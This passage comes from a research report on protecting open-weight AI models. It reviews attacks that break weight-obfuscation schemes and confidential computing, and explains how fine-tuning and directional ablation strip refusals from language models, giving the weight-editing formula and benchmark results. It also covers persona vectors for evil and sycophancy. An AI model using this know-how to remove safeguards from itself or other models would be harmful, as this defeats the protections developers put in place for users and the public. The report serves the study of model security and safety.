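$$\tilde{w}_i = p_i w_i + q_i v$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are secret numbers that differ from column to column. The scheme then shuffles the columns as before. ArrowMatch did little better against this scheme than against a fully shielded model. Wang and colleagues also argued that recovering the weights would amount to solving learning with errors, a mathematical problem cryptographers believe is hard.

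A year later, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues broke ArrowCloak in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026). Every column contains some of the same arrow $v$, so an attacker can detect its direction by looking at all the columns together. The researchers estimated this direction with a standard matrix calculation and removed it from both the disguised and the public weights. They could then match the columns by direction again, and they recovered 99.92 to 100% of the matches without querying the private model or using training data. On classification tasks, the rebuilt models agreed with the originals on 94.39 to 99.54% of test inputs.

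They also found that the security argument ran in the wrong direction. To show that ArrowCloak was as hard to break as the learning with errors problem, Wang and colleagues needed to prove that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve that problem. Wang and colleagues had only rewritten ArrowCloak in a form that looks similar to the problem.

Adding more secret vectors makes the model harder to rebuild, but each one adds computation. Liu and colleagues tested this on a small language model whose matrices are 768 numbers wide. With 64 vectors, the rebuilt model agreed with the original 95.53% of the time. With 512, agreement fell to 48.05%, about what guessing would give on a task with two possible answers. But removing the effect of 512 vectors from the result of a 768 by 768 matrix takes about 786,000 multiplications per token, compared with 590,000 for the matrix itself, so the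 TEE would do less work if it performed the whole multiplication.

The September 2026 paper by Zhou and colleagues suggests that the weakness goes beyond individual schemes. It shows that many published disguises combine the same few operations: shuffling, scaling, changing a few scattered entries, and adding a small number of shared directions. The paper's attack worked against several prominent schemes, including ArrowCloak and LoRO, which was meant to protect the weights while making the model only 1.49 times slower. Designers often change the secret numbers regularly to stop attackers from collecting information, but here each change gave the attacker another disguised version of the same weights to compare.

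Zhou and colleagues then added two new kinds of mixing, which on average made their attack only as effective as one that can only query the model. They don't claim that this defence is secure in general, and they tested it only against their existing attack, without adapting that attack to it. In *SLIM*, Wang, Guan and colleagues observe that existing schemes are either slow or insecure, and propose a new one.

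A disguise has to be simple enough for a TEE to undo with little computation, and that simplicity leaves patterns that an attacker can look for. A public model makes the patterns much easier to find because it shows roughly what the hidden weights should look like. An attacker couldn't make these particular comparisons if the company trained its model from scratch and never published a closely related one. The experiments used fairly small models, with at most about 1.5 billion weights.

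The threat to trained values is slightly different from the threat to trade secrets, because the attacker in these experiments already has the public model and could try to remove its refusals without stealing anything. Recovering the disguised weights matters if the private version has dangerous abilities that the public one lacks, or if the developer added the values during private fine-tuning and the attacker wants that version without them.

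### Secure servers and physical attacks

Data-centre processors avoid many of the phone's limits. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA offer confidential computing, which extends the protection of a TEE to a whole virtual machine or a graphics processor. According to *TEE.fail*, a research project on attacks against this technology, confidential computing aims to protect data even from attackers with full control of the machine's software. A developer could use it to run a model on a customer's server without showing the customer the weights. Liu and colleagues note that support on graphics processors is still mostly limited to recent NVIDIA server products, so it does little for ordinary laptops.

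In October 2025, the *TEE.fail* team, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, showed that someone with physical access to a server could bypass the protection. The team placed a device between the processor and its memory and recorded the data passing between them, according to SecurityWeek. The equipment cost under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

The processors encrypt this data, but according to SC Media the encryption is deterministic, so the same value at the same location always encrypts to the same result. An observer can notice repeated values and use them to infer secrets. The team extracted cryptographic keys from Intel and AMD systems, including attestation keys from fully updated machines.

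A stolen attestation key is especially serious because a developer's server relies on attestation to decide whether to release the model's key. An attacker can use the stolen key to sign a statement that an unprotected machine is a genuine TEE. A server that accepts the statement will then send the model's key to a machine where the attacker can read everything. The Hacker News reports that the researchers could also use stolen keys to undermine NVIDIA's confidential computing and run AI workloads without any TEE protection. Two other attacks on TEEs, Battering RAM and WireTap, had appeared weeks before.

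Goodin (2025) reports in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that these TEEs withstand an attacker who controls the operating system but not cheap physical attacks. This is a problem for a developer who wants to keep weights from a machine's owner, because the owner has physical access. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix. However, the *TEE.fail* experiments were on servers, and a phone's memory is usually much harder to reach, so they don't show that the same equipment would work on a phone.

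### Who is stopped by a delay? 

The record supports the claim that obfuscation and split models merely delay an attacker. ModelObfuscator was published about 15 months before a follow-up recovered nearly all the weights. ArrowCloak lasted a year, and LoRO less. These intervals are based on publication dates, so a private attacker may have been able to succeed much earlier. Once a method is public, repeating it is quick. The number of operations in the slowest step of the attack on ArrowCloak grows with the cube of a matrix's width. For 4,096 columns, that is roughly 69 billion basic operations, a modest amount of work for an ordinary computer.

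By contrast, when a TEE holds the whole model, an attacker who can't get around the isolation makes no progress by waiting. But a new flaw can end the protection suddenly, and if every customer has the same model, one successful extraction can release the weights for all of them. Giving each device its own key doesn't prevent this, because the decrypted weights are identical.

How useful a delay is depends on the attacker and on what is being protected. Machine owners with only a casual interest in removing a model's refusals may give up when they find an encrypted file, at least until someone shares an altered copy. A determined owner can keep working on the same device for months. A year's delay may still satisfy a company protecting a trade secret, since its model will probably have lost much of its commercial value by then. The delay is less useful for protecting dangerous knowledge,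 which an old model can still provide after someone removes its refusals.

An intruder who wants to alter another person's copy is easier to stop than the machine's owner. Huang and colleagues point out that observing a running model is practical on the attacker's own device but much harder on someone else's. The intruder can first study an obfuscated model on their own device, so obfuscation alone gives limited protection. But an intruder attacking over a network can't use physical attacks against a TEE. Even a short delay can help, because the next update may replace the altered model.

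Keeping the decryption key in the original device's chip can give lasting protection against a thief who copies only the encrypted file. The thief would have to break the encryption, steal the device as well, or find a readable copy somewhere else. In a data centre, confidential computing offers similar protection against someone who breaks in remotely. It is much weaker against an employee who can open the server and attach equipment to its memory.

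## How are trained values held in the weights?

A model file holds trained values in the same matrices as the model's knowledge and skills, because developers train a language model in stages and every stage adjusts those matrices. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, which gives it most of its knowledge and skills. The result is a base model, which continues text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. If someone asks it a question, it may well produce another question. Later training turns the base model into an assistant and produces its refusals. Developers usually fine-tune it on example answers, then use preference training, which makes the better of two answers more probable.

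A base model can produce both harmful answers and refusals before any safety training. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful requests to two base models and their chat versions. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and the base version of Gemma 7B to 85.4%, compared with 0% and 2.1% for the chat versions. When the researchers made the base models begin each answer with a short apology and refusal, harmful answers fell to 2.1% for Llama and 1.0% for Gemma. The base models had learned in pretraining that text that opens with a refusal seldom goes on to comply.

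So later training can make a model refuse mainly by changing how it begins. This may take only a small change, because the model chooses each token by comparing scores. If two tokens have scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, the ratio of their probabilities is

$$\frac{p_1}{p_2} = e^{\,s_1 - s_2}$$

Suppose a model's reply to a harmful request can plausibly start only with "Sure" or "I", as in "I cannot". If "Sure" scores 2 points higher, the model picks it 88% of the time. If training lowers that score by 4 points, the model picks "Sure" only 12% of the time. It still has the knowledge to continue after "Sure", and raising the score by 4 points would restore the old behaviour. For this reason, attackers who fine-tune a model are often removing its refusals rather than teaching it anything harmful, as Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) note in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*.

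### The refusal direction

One can picture a token's activations at a given layer as an arrow in a space with several thousand dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction in this space that controls refusal. They studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. For each model, they averaged the activations over a set of harmful requests and subtracted the average over a set of harmless ones:

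$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Measuring at different places in the model gave the researchers different results, so they had many candidates. They kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing other behaviour least.

Removing the direction from the activations reduced the share of harmful requests to which Llama 3 8B responded with a typical refusal phrase from 95% to 1%. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

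Removing the direction is called directional ablation. If $r$ has length 1 and $h$ is an activation, the new activation is

$$h' = h - (r \cdot h)\,r$$

In a two-dimensional example with $r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (2, 1)$, the component of $h$ along $r$ is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.0$. Subtracting $2.0 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6)$ from $h$ leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, which has no component along $r$ because $0.6 \times 0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0$. The component at right angles to $r$ is 1.0 both before and after the subtraction. In a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers, the operation removes one dimension and leaves the other 4,095 unchanged, which helps to explain why most abilities survive it.

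The same operation can become part of the weights. A matrix $W$ that receives an input $t$ adds $Wt$ to the activation. Removing the part of $Wt$ along $r$ gives

$$Wt - r\,(r^{\top} W t) = (W - r\,r^{\top} W)\,t$$

Replacing $W$ with the matrix in brackets therefore has the same effect as removing the direction every time the model runs. If every matrix that adds to the activations is replaced this way, the model can no longer represent the direction. The new weights are computed from the old ones by multiplication and subtraction, which requires no training and no examples of harmful answers. The change to each matrix has the same form as a LoRA add-on of rank 1, the lowest rank possible.

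Arditi and colleagues also found that the refusal direction existed before the models had learned to refuse. In the four base models they checked, harmful requests produced activations that pointed along that direction in the chat model, and harmless requests did not. Safety training seems to have linked an existing signal to refusal.

It is less clear what the signal represents. The researchers call it a refusal direction because of what it does, but acknowledge that it could stand for something like harm or danger. An edited Llama 3 8B could still write a refusal sentence when asked, so the edit had not simply blocked certain words. When asked which of five requests it should reject, the edited model chose the same three as the original but gave incoherent reasons. It apparently retained some of its training about which requests to refuse, even though it no longer refused them.

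*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracted the direction from two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and confirmed that adding or removing it changed refusals as expected. Both models are still fairly small, and Arditi and colleagues caution that their result may not hold for larger or proprietary ones. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, notes that the original demonstration was in English.

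### More than one direction

Averaging activations is only one way to find a direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, instead searched for directions by trial and adjustment, much as training adjusts weights. They looked for directions that made a model refuse when added, made it comply when removed, and left its answers to harmless requests alone. They found several per model, and whole regions in which every direction worked. Such a region is a cone, made up of all the combinations

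$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

where the $b_i$ are directions at right angles to one another. With two of them, the cone is a quarter of a plane.

Directions at right angles can still interact, because later layers combine the activations non-linearly. The team therefore also searched for directions that removing one of the others does not affect. They found more than one such direction and concluded that several distinct mechanisms contribute to refusal.

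In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 categories of request, including hate speech, requests too vague to answer, and requests that treat the model as if it had a body. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. A value of 1 means that two directions are the same, and 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Some pairs were almost at right angles.

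Yet adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. As the model refused more harmful requests, it also refused more harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing information. When the team broke the activations down into smaller features, they found a core set that many kinds of refusal shared and others specific to particular kinds.

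Removing the directions showed the differences between them more clearly. Without the safety direction, the model refused far fewer harmful requests, but it still refused roughly 30 to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety, such as incomplete questions. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories suppressed refusals much more widely.

These results weaken the claim that refusal is a single direction, but they are of little help to a defender. In the models tested, the safety refusals that an attacker wants to remove still depended heavily on one direction. Having several workable directions also gives an attacker more than one to try. Multiple mechanisms would help a defender only if training could make them redundant, so that a model kept refusing after losing one.

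### The first few tokens

Qi and colleagues studied the model's output rather than its activations, and asked at which point in an answer safety training makes a difference. They took harmful answers to their 330 requests and fed them, token by token, to a base model and its chat version. At each position, they compared the probabilities that the two models gave to the next token. If the chat model gives token $v$ probability $p(v)$ and the base model gives it $q(v)$, the difference between them is

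$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

which is zero when the models agree completely. For both Llama and Gemma, the difference was much larger over the first few tokens than later in the answer. If a harmful answer was already under way, the chat model continued it much as the base model would have. When the researchers supplied more and more of a harmful answer's opening, the share of harmful answers from the chat models rose from near zero to over 50%.

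"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" argues that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer, and attributes this to how developers train models. People who write example answers don't start giving harmful instructions and then refuse, so the model never sees how to recover from a harmful opening. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own answers. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalized for continuing one.

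Shallow training also helps explain why fine-tuning can undo refusals so quickly. A chat model assigns very low probability to the first tokens of a harmful answer, so those tokens produce the largest gradients and their probabilities change fastest. In one experiment, six updates to the weights raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

The refusal direction may be part of the same mechanism. Arditi and colleagues measured it at the tokens between the end of the request and the start of the answer, where the model selects its opening. If the direction mainly determines that opening, then removing the direction would have a similar effect to supplying a different opening. This is an inference from two separate sets of experiments, neither of which tested it directly.

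Developers can extend the effect of safety training further into an answer. Qi and colleagues did so by adding training examples that start harmfully and then turn to a refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the training examples. Across three models, this roughly tripled the total suppression of unsafe tokens compared with standard preference training. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale. The models also gave safer answers when someone supplied a harmful opening. However, that result comes from testing unusual prompts, and a model that passes such a test can still be vulnerable to changes in its weights.

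A model's internal recognition of harm is also less shallow than its behaviour. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn partway through answers, and examined the activations at those tokens. The activations for harmful and harmless answers became easier to tell apart as the answers grew longer. Activations at the ordinary words of the answer gave a much weaker signal. So a chat model may carry information that its answer is harmful and still continue the answer.

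### Reversion to pretrained behaviour

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose a more general reason why later training is easy to undo. They argue that a model tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining, and call this tendency elasticity. Their theory treats a model as a way of compressing its training data, since a model that predicts text well can also store it in fewer bits. If further training disturbs the model, its fit to each earlier dataset should worsen in inverse proportion to the dataset's size:

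$$|D_{1}|\,\Delta_{1} \approx |D_{2}|\,\Delta_{2}$$

Here $|D_i|$ is the size of a dataset and $\Delta_i$ is the change in the model's fit to it. If a model had 10,000 times as much pretraining data as safety data, a small disturbance would damage its fit to the safety data about 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. The researchers compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the softer spring stretches further under the same pull.

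In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a base model and saved copies at three points. They then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones (forward training) and later copies on the answers of earlier ones (backward training). Across three Llama models and three datasets, backward training had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, meaning that those answers were easier to learn. Some differences were substantial, such as 0.1666 against 0.2346, but the smallest was 0.1719 against 0.1721. Loss also depends on how predictable the target text is, so some of the advantage may have come from the earlier copies writing simpler answers.

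The second experiment is more relevant to tampering. The team trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, either writing positive film reviews or giving safe answers, and then on examples of the opposite. Models with more of the desired training scored better at first, but their scores fell faster, and the decline slowed as they approached their pretrained behaviour. The initial fall was also steeper for models with more pretraining and, in a comparison of three sizes up to 7 billion weights, for larger models. If this pattern continues at larger scales, adding more safety examples of the usual kind won't make a model's values much more durable.

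The theory relies on strong simplifications. It assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, and its central theorem describes a model trained on all the datasets together, whereas real developers train on them one after another. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the resources to test the effect across all of pretraining and later training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) finds that dataset size isn't the only factor, because some fine-tuning examples trigger much more reversion than others, especially those whose answers differ sharply from what the safety-trained model would predict.

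An attacker can also revert the model only partly, undoing one product of later training and keeping the rest. After Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama 3 8B, the model had lost its refusals but still behaved like an assistant, and its answers to harmless requests were often word for word the same as before.

### Honesty, care and character

Refusals happen at a recognisable moment and often use stock phrases. Honesty affects the content of a whole answer, and care for the user may show in what the answer includes. Models may not store these values in the same way.

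A model's judgement that a request is harmful seems to be partly separate from its refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that activations at the end of a request grouped according to whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, in the fixed text that chat software adds after each request, they grouped according to whether the model would refuse. Leaving out that fixed text reduced Llama 3 8B's refusals of harmful requests from 96.0% to 58.9%, and those of two other models by 15 to 17 percentage points. In a task designed for the study, adding the harmfulness direction and adding the refusal direction had opposite effects, which is good evidence that the two are distinct. An attacker who removes refusals may therefore leave the model's recognition of harm in place, though that recognition prevents harm only if it affects what the model does.

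For character traits, the closest equivalent to the refusal direction is a persona vector. Researchers find one by prompting a model to show a trait and then to suppress it, and subtracting the average activations in the second case from those in the first. *Persona vectors* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the research, describes models' personalities as highly fluid and liable to change unexpectedly. It reports directions for evil, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and a tendency to invent facts. The researchers used these directions to predict and control personality changes during training. According to The Decoder, the models they tested included Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

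Such directions also appear very early in pretraining. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) examined 17 published checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, saved at different stages of training. They looked for vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) and could extract the first ones after 0.22% of pretraining. Adding these early vectors to the finished chat model still brought out the traits, although their cosine similarity to the final versions was only about 0.3. Humour developed much more slowly than evil. Results for a second model, Apertus-8B, were broadly similar.

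In the same study, the first stage of later training weakened only impoliteness. Preference training reduced the model's tendency towards evil and sycophancy, but the directions remained usable afterwards. The team concludes that later training adjusts how strongly a model expresses traits it already has. This resembles the account of refusal and implies that someone with the file could strengthen an unwanted trait that the developer had weakened but not removed.

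The assistant character as a whole may depend on a similar structure. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links a model's default persona to one direction in its activations and calls the model's position along it "somewhat fragile". Deliberate prompting and some ordinary conversations can move the model away from the assistant end.

Fine-tuning can also change a model's character. In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues trained three open-weight models to adopt 11 personas, including a deeply caring one and a malevolent one. They tested which traits the models favoured in their choices and found broad changes in character. They also report that training shaped character more effectively than giving instructions or adding vectors to the models' activations.

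Training on a narrow task can also shift a model's character by accident. In some experiments, models trained to write insecure code began giving malicious answers on unrelated subjects. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) suggests that moving the model along an existing "evil" direction fits the new examples more efficiently than learning the narrow habit alone. On this hypothesis, a persona vector controls whether many behaviours already in the weights appear, so a small edit could have wide effects.

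There is less direct evidence about honesty. In all 13 models that Arditi and colleagues edited, removing the refusal direction lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by 1.0 to 5.9 percentage points. When asked why the government lies about alien spacecraft, the original Llama 3 8B rejected the premise, while the edited one suggested motives for a cover-up. This might mean that refusal and truthfulness share some mechanisms. But removing the directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found by searching lowered scores 40% less on average, so part of the drop came from an imprecise choice of direction. The test also doesn't measure whether a model tries to deceive its user.

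None of these studies removed honesty or care from a model and then measured what remained. Finding a direction that makes a model act maliciously doesn't show where its ordinary good conduct comes from, and subtracting that direction is not the same as removing care. It is unknown whether a value like honesty depends on one direction, on many, or on knowledge spread so widely that an attacker couldn't remove it without damaging the model's abilities. The findings on shallow training may not apply to honesty, because a model has to be honest throughout a response, not only in its opening words.

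## How easily have trained values been removed, and what survives?

Since 2023, researchers have removed refusals from dozens of open-weight models, usually with few training examples and little money. It is less clear how this affects the models' honesty, character and recognition of harm.

### Early fine-tuning attacks

Three teams published results on removing trained values in October 2023. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's public interface for less than $0.20. When they tested it on 330 harmful requests, the share of answers with the worst harm rating had risen from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama 2 7B Chat, an open-weight model, the share rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.3% with fifty.

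The team also trained the models on ten examples that had no harmful content but taught them to put obedience first. This raised the rate to 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama. Even ordinary instruction-following data weakened the refusals, though much less, raising the rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. An owner who fine-tunes a model for an innocent purpose may therefore damage its refusals by accident.

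In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained eight chat models from five organisations on 100 harmful examples, using about one hour of GPU time. The models violated safety rules on 0 to 25.5% of 200 test requests before this training and on 98 to 99.5% afterwards, although the training examples did not cover the categories of the test requests. The examples were all in English, but the altered Llama 2 13B also complied with 98.5% of the requests in Chinese and 92.5% in French.

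The attack also worked on a much larger model. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) spent less than $200 and used one graphics processor to reduce the model's refusals from 744 of 783 harmful requests to five.

Costs soon fell further. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the refusals from Llama 3 8B in five minutes for less than $0.50, and from the 70B version in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. An attacker can store the change as an add-on of under 100 MB, which other people can attach to their own copies of the model without any training.

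### TamperBench

The early studies used different models, attacks and tests, so their results don't show which models are hardest to alter. TamperBench, which Hossain and colleagues published in February 2026 and revised for a conference in August, tests all 21 of its open-weight models in the same way. The models come from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and have 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Some are base models and some have had later training. Five are versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had hardened against attacks.

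Eight of the nine attacks change the weights:

- Two use harmless text, to imitate an owner who weakens the refusals by accident. One changes every weight and the other trains a LoRA add-on.
- Two use harmful examples, again with full fine-tuning or LoRA.
- One uses harmful examples translated into French.
- Three use jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful examples with a trick that people use to get around refusals in ordinary prompts. The model learns to comply whenever the trick appears.

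The remaining attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the vectors that represent the prompt inside the model.

The team measured ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and an altered model could lose at most 10% of its original score. A separate language model graded the answers to harmful requests, and its marks combine into a score from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = (1 - r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8}$$

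Here $r$ is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it doesn't, while $s$ and $c$ are marks from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing the answer is. Under the malicious attacks, Llama 3 8B Instruct refused 10% of requests on average, and its answers averaged 4.82 for specificity and 4.75 for convincingness. In the formula, these averages give $0.90 \times 7.57 / 8 \approx 0.85$, which matches the team's reported average score.

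Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one attack. One form of jailbreak-tuning, which sets a model's training to be helpful against its training to refuse, averaged 0.84 and produced the highest score for 14 of the 21 models. Full fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.82 and LoRA 0.81, so an attacker loses little by using LoRA, which takes less compute. The other two forms of jailbreak-tuning averaged 0.79 and 0.76, and the French examples averaged 0.76. Adjusting the prompt vectors had a fairly mild effect on models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Training on harmless text also did less damage, but it still left Llama 3 8B Instruct with an average score of 0.35.

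The ranking of models is less informative because the scores are close together. Unhardened models with 7 or 8 billion weights averaged between 0.82 and 0.85 under malicious attacks, and their worst scores fell between 0.86 and 0.90. Mistral 7B Instruct was among the highest at 0.90, but it had started at 0.64, so the attacks had less to remove.

Later training seemed to make some models more resistant to attack and others less resistant. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 under malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for its base version. It refused slightly more often and gave somewhat poorer answers when it complied. Among the Llama models, the instruction-trained versions scored higher than the base versions. The two versions with 8 billion weights refused equally often, but the instruction-trained one gave slightly more specific and convincing harmful answers because its training in following instructions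 survived the attack.

Larger models were no better protected, though only two were tested, with one or two attacks each. After LoRA training on harmful examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8B models in the same families.

In the February version of their paper, Hossain and colleagues described one of the methods for hardening models as a leading defence, but in the revised version they concluded that current defences of this kind largely fail.

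### Altered models in circulation

By 2026, removing refusals no longer required much skill. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* describes an investigation that year by the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group. The Financial Times used a freely available program to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions about a lethal poison that the original had refused to discuss. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered questions about a chemical attack and wrote code for stealing credit card details.

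The test shows that a journalist can carry out the removal. It gives no success rate and doesn't measure what the altered models could still do. Google responded that the technique is "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said it evaluates its models before release.

WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a 2026 NPR report, found more than 6,000 models altered by directional ablation on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, up from about 600 in 2024. According to a research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, ablated models now outnumber those altered by other methods. These counts measure uploaded files, which probably include several versions of the same original model, and don't show how many people use them.

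Other figures come from people with something to promote. The creator of the program that the Financial Times used told the newspaper that people had made more than 3,500 altered models with it and downloaded them 13 million times. He also claimed to have removed the safeguards from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. The chief executive of Alice, which sells safety testing to AI developers, told NPR that anyone with a $400 laptop can run the process. Neither news report describes an independent check of these claims. The laptop claim is plausible for small models, which need little computing power, but a $400 laptop couldn't hold a model with 70 billion weights.

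SC Media, summarising a TechCrunch report, describes a company that sells access to altered open-weight models, including a version of GLM-5.3, through a web browser or a programming interface, so customers don't need the model file. The company says it wants to help security teams reproduce what attackers do. It offers optional filters but had not yet introduced strong identity checks. The report gives no measurements of how often the altered model complies or how capable it is.

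It is much harder to find out what people do with these models, because they run on private machines and the developers can't see the prompts. NPR reports some anecdotes, including one about a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives for an attack on a building. It also describes legitimate uses, such as security research and simulations of terrorist attacks for the police.

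### What removal costs in ability

Most measured losses of ability are small, but careless tampering can cause large ones. The table gives percentage scores before and after tampering.

| Source | Model and change | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat, fine-tuning | Average of six tests | 47.2 | 47.3 |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 2 13B Chat, fine-tuning | Average of six tests | 55.8 | 55.1 |
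| Yang and colleagues | Vicuna 7B, fine-tuning | Average of six tests | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2 70B Chat, LoRA | General knowledge | 62 | 63 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, full fine-tuning with no limit on lost ability | Knowledge and reasoning | 59 | 18 |

The attack by Yang and colleagues hardly changed Baichuan 2 7B Chat's overall average, but the model's score fell from 74.1 to 67.8 on a test of common sense and rose from 35.7 to 43.6 on a test of reasoning. The researchers suggest that safety training may have held back some abilities, which the attack then restored, but they did not test this explanation.

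The side effects of directional ablation vary widely. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compared four programs for this edit on 16 chat models with about 7 to 15 billion weights, but reported ability results for only a few of them. In a comparison on three models, two of the simpler programs lowered grade-school maths scores by an average of only 0.28 and 0.13 percentage points. The largest drop in the study was 18.81 points, or 26.5% of the original score, which implies a fall from about 71% to 52%. The largest gain was 1.51 points, which may well be chance because each score had a standard error of 1.2 to 1.4 points.

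Maths problems are a sensitive test because they take several steps, and a small mistake in one can spoil the answer. Young also compared the probabilities that the original and edited models gave to the first token of their answers to 100 harmless requests. A score of 0 means no change, and Young counts scores below 0.1 as excellent preservation and above 1 as a significant shift. One program's scores ranged from 0.043 to 1.646, depending on the model.

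A patient attacker can try several edits and keep the best, so they can probably achieve the small losses, but someone who runs a program once and never checks the result may get the large ones.

General tests may also miss the abilities that matter most for misuse. In TamperBench, changes in MMLU-Pro scores did not correlate with changes in scores on a test of biology research skills. A model that stays within the 10% limit may therefore have lost much of its biology skill or none of it.

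### How benchmarks can overstate success

Many studies detect refusals by searching answers for phrases such as "I cannot". Young warns that this method can miss refusals worded differently, and can count an answer as a refusal because it includes a warning, even if it still gives harmful instructions. The method also counts an edited model that produces nonsense as having stopped refusing. Young therefore treats the results as a rough proxy and doesn't claim that they measure harmful content.

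Human readers can correct some of these mistakes. Lermen and colleagues had a person read all 886 answers from their altered 70B model, including some about copyright, and added any refusals the phrase search had missed. Yang and colleagues had two people grade an altered model's answers for harm. The graders rated 76% extremely harmful and 18% very harmful, which suggests the model's compliance went beyond a change of wording.

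Grading the quality of answers also shows when a model is merely incompetent rather than resistant. Under malicious attacks in TamperBench, the smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 and the 8B version averaged 0.84. The small model scored lower mainly because its harmful answers were less specific and less convincing. The two refused about equally often, the small model 12% of the time and the 8B version 10%.

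Even the better score depends on the grader. When Hossain and colleagues used a different automatic grader, the average under malicious attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.76 for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 0.76 to 0.62 for Qwen3-4B. The main differences between model families stayed the same, so comparisons within the benchmark are more reliable than the exact values. Neither grader checks whether the instructions would work, and a detailed, convincing answer can still be wrong, particularly from a model with only a few billion weights.

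### Does the model still recognise harm?

Tampering could delete a trained value, so that nothing in the weights encodes it any more. It could also suppress the value, leaving it in the weights but reducing its influence on what the model does, or replace it with another disposition, such as obedience or malice. A test of refusals can't distinguish between these outcomes, so a researcher has to examine the model's activations, test other behaviour, or see how easily the value comes back.

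The evidence mostly suggests that a model's recognition of harm is suppressed rather than erased. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* examined harmful requests that three chat models had mistakenly accepted, and found that the signal for harm was still present but the signal for refusal was not.

The paper also reports that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests barely changed their internal signal for harm. This fits an earlier result from Arditi and colleagues. When they gave their edited model a list of requests and asked it to choose which to reject, it still picked the same requests.

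The researchers used the surviving signal to build a detector that flags harmful requests. It performed about as well as Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta trained for this job, or better, and it kept working after fine-tuning attacks. The detector could help a provider who lets customers fine-tune a model on the provider's own servers. It wouldn't stop someone who runs the model on their own machine, because they can run it without the detector.

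The experiments covered models with 7 or 8 billion weights. A determined attacker could presumably also train against the harm signal, but few attackers would have a reason to, since the model already gives them the answers they want.

### Honesty and character after refusals are gone

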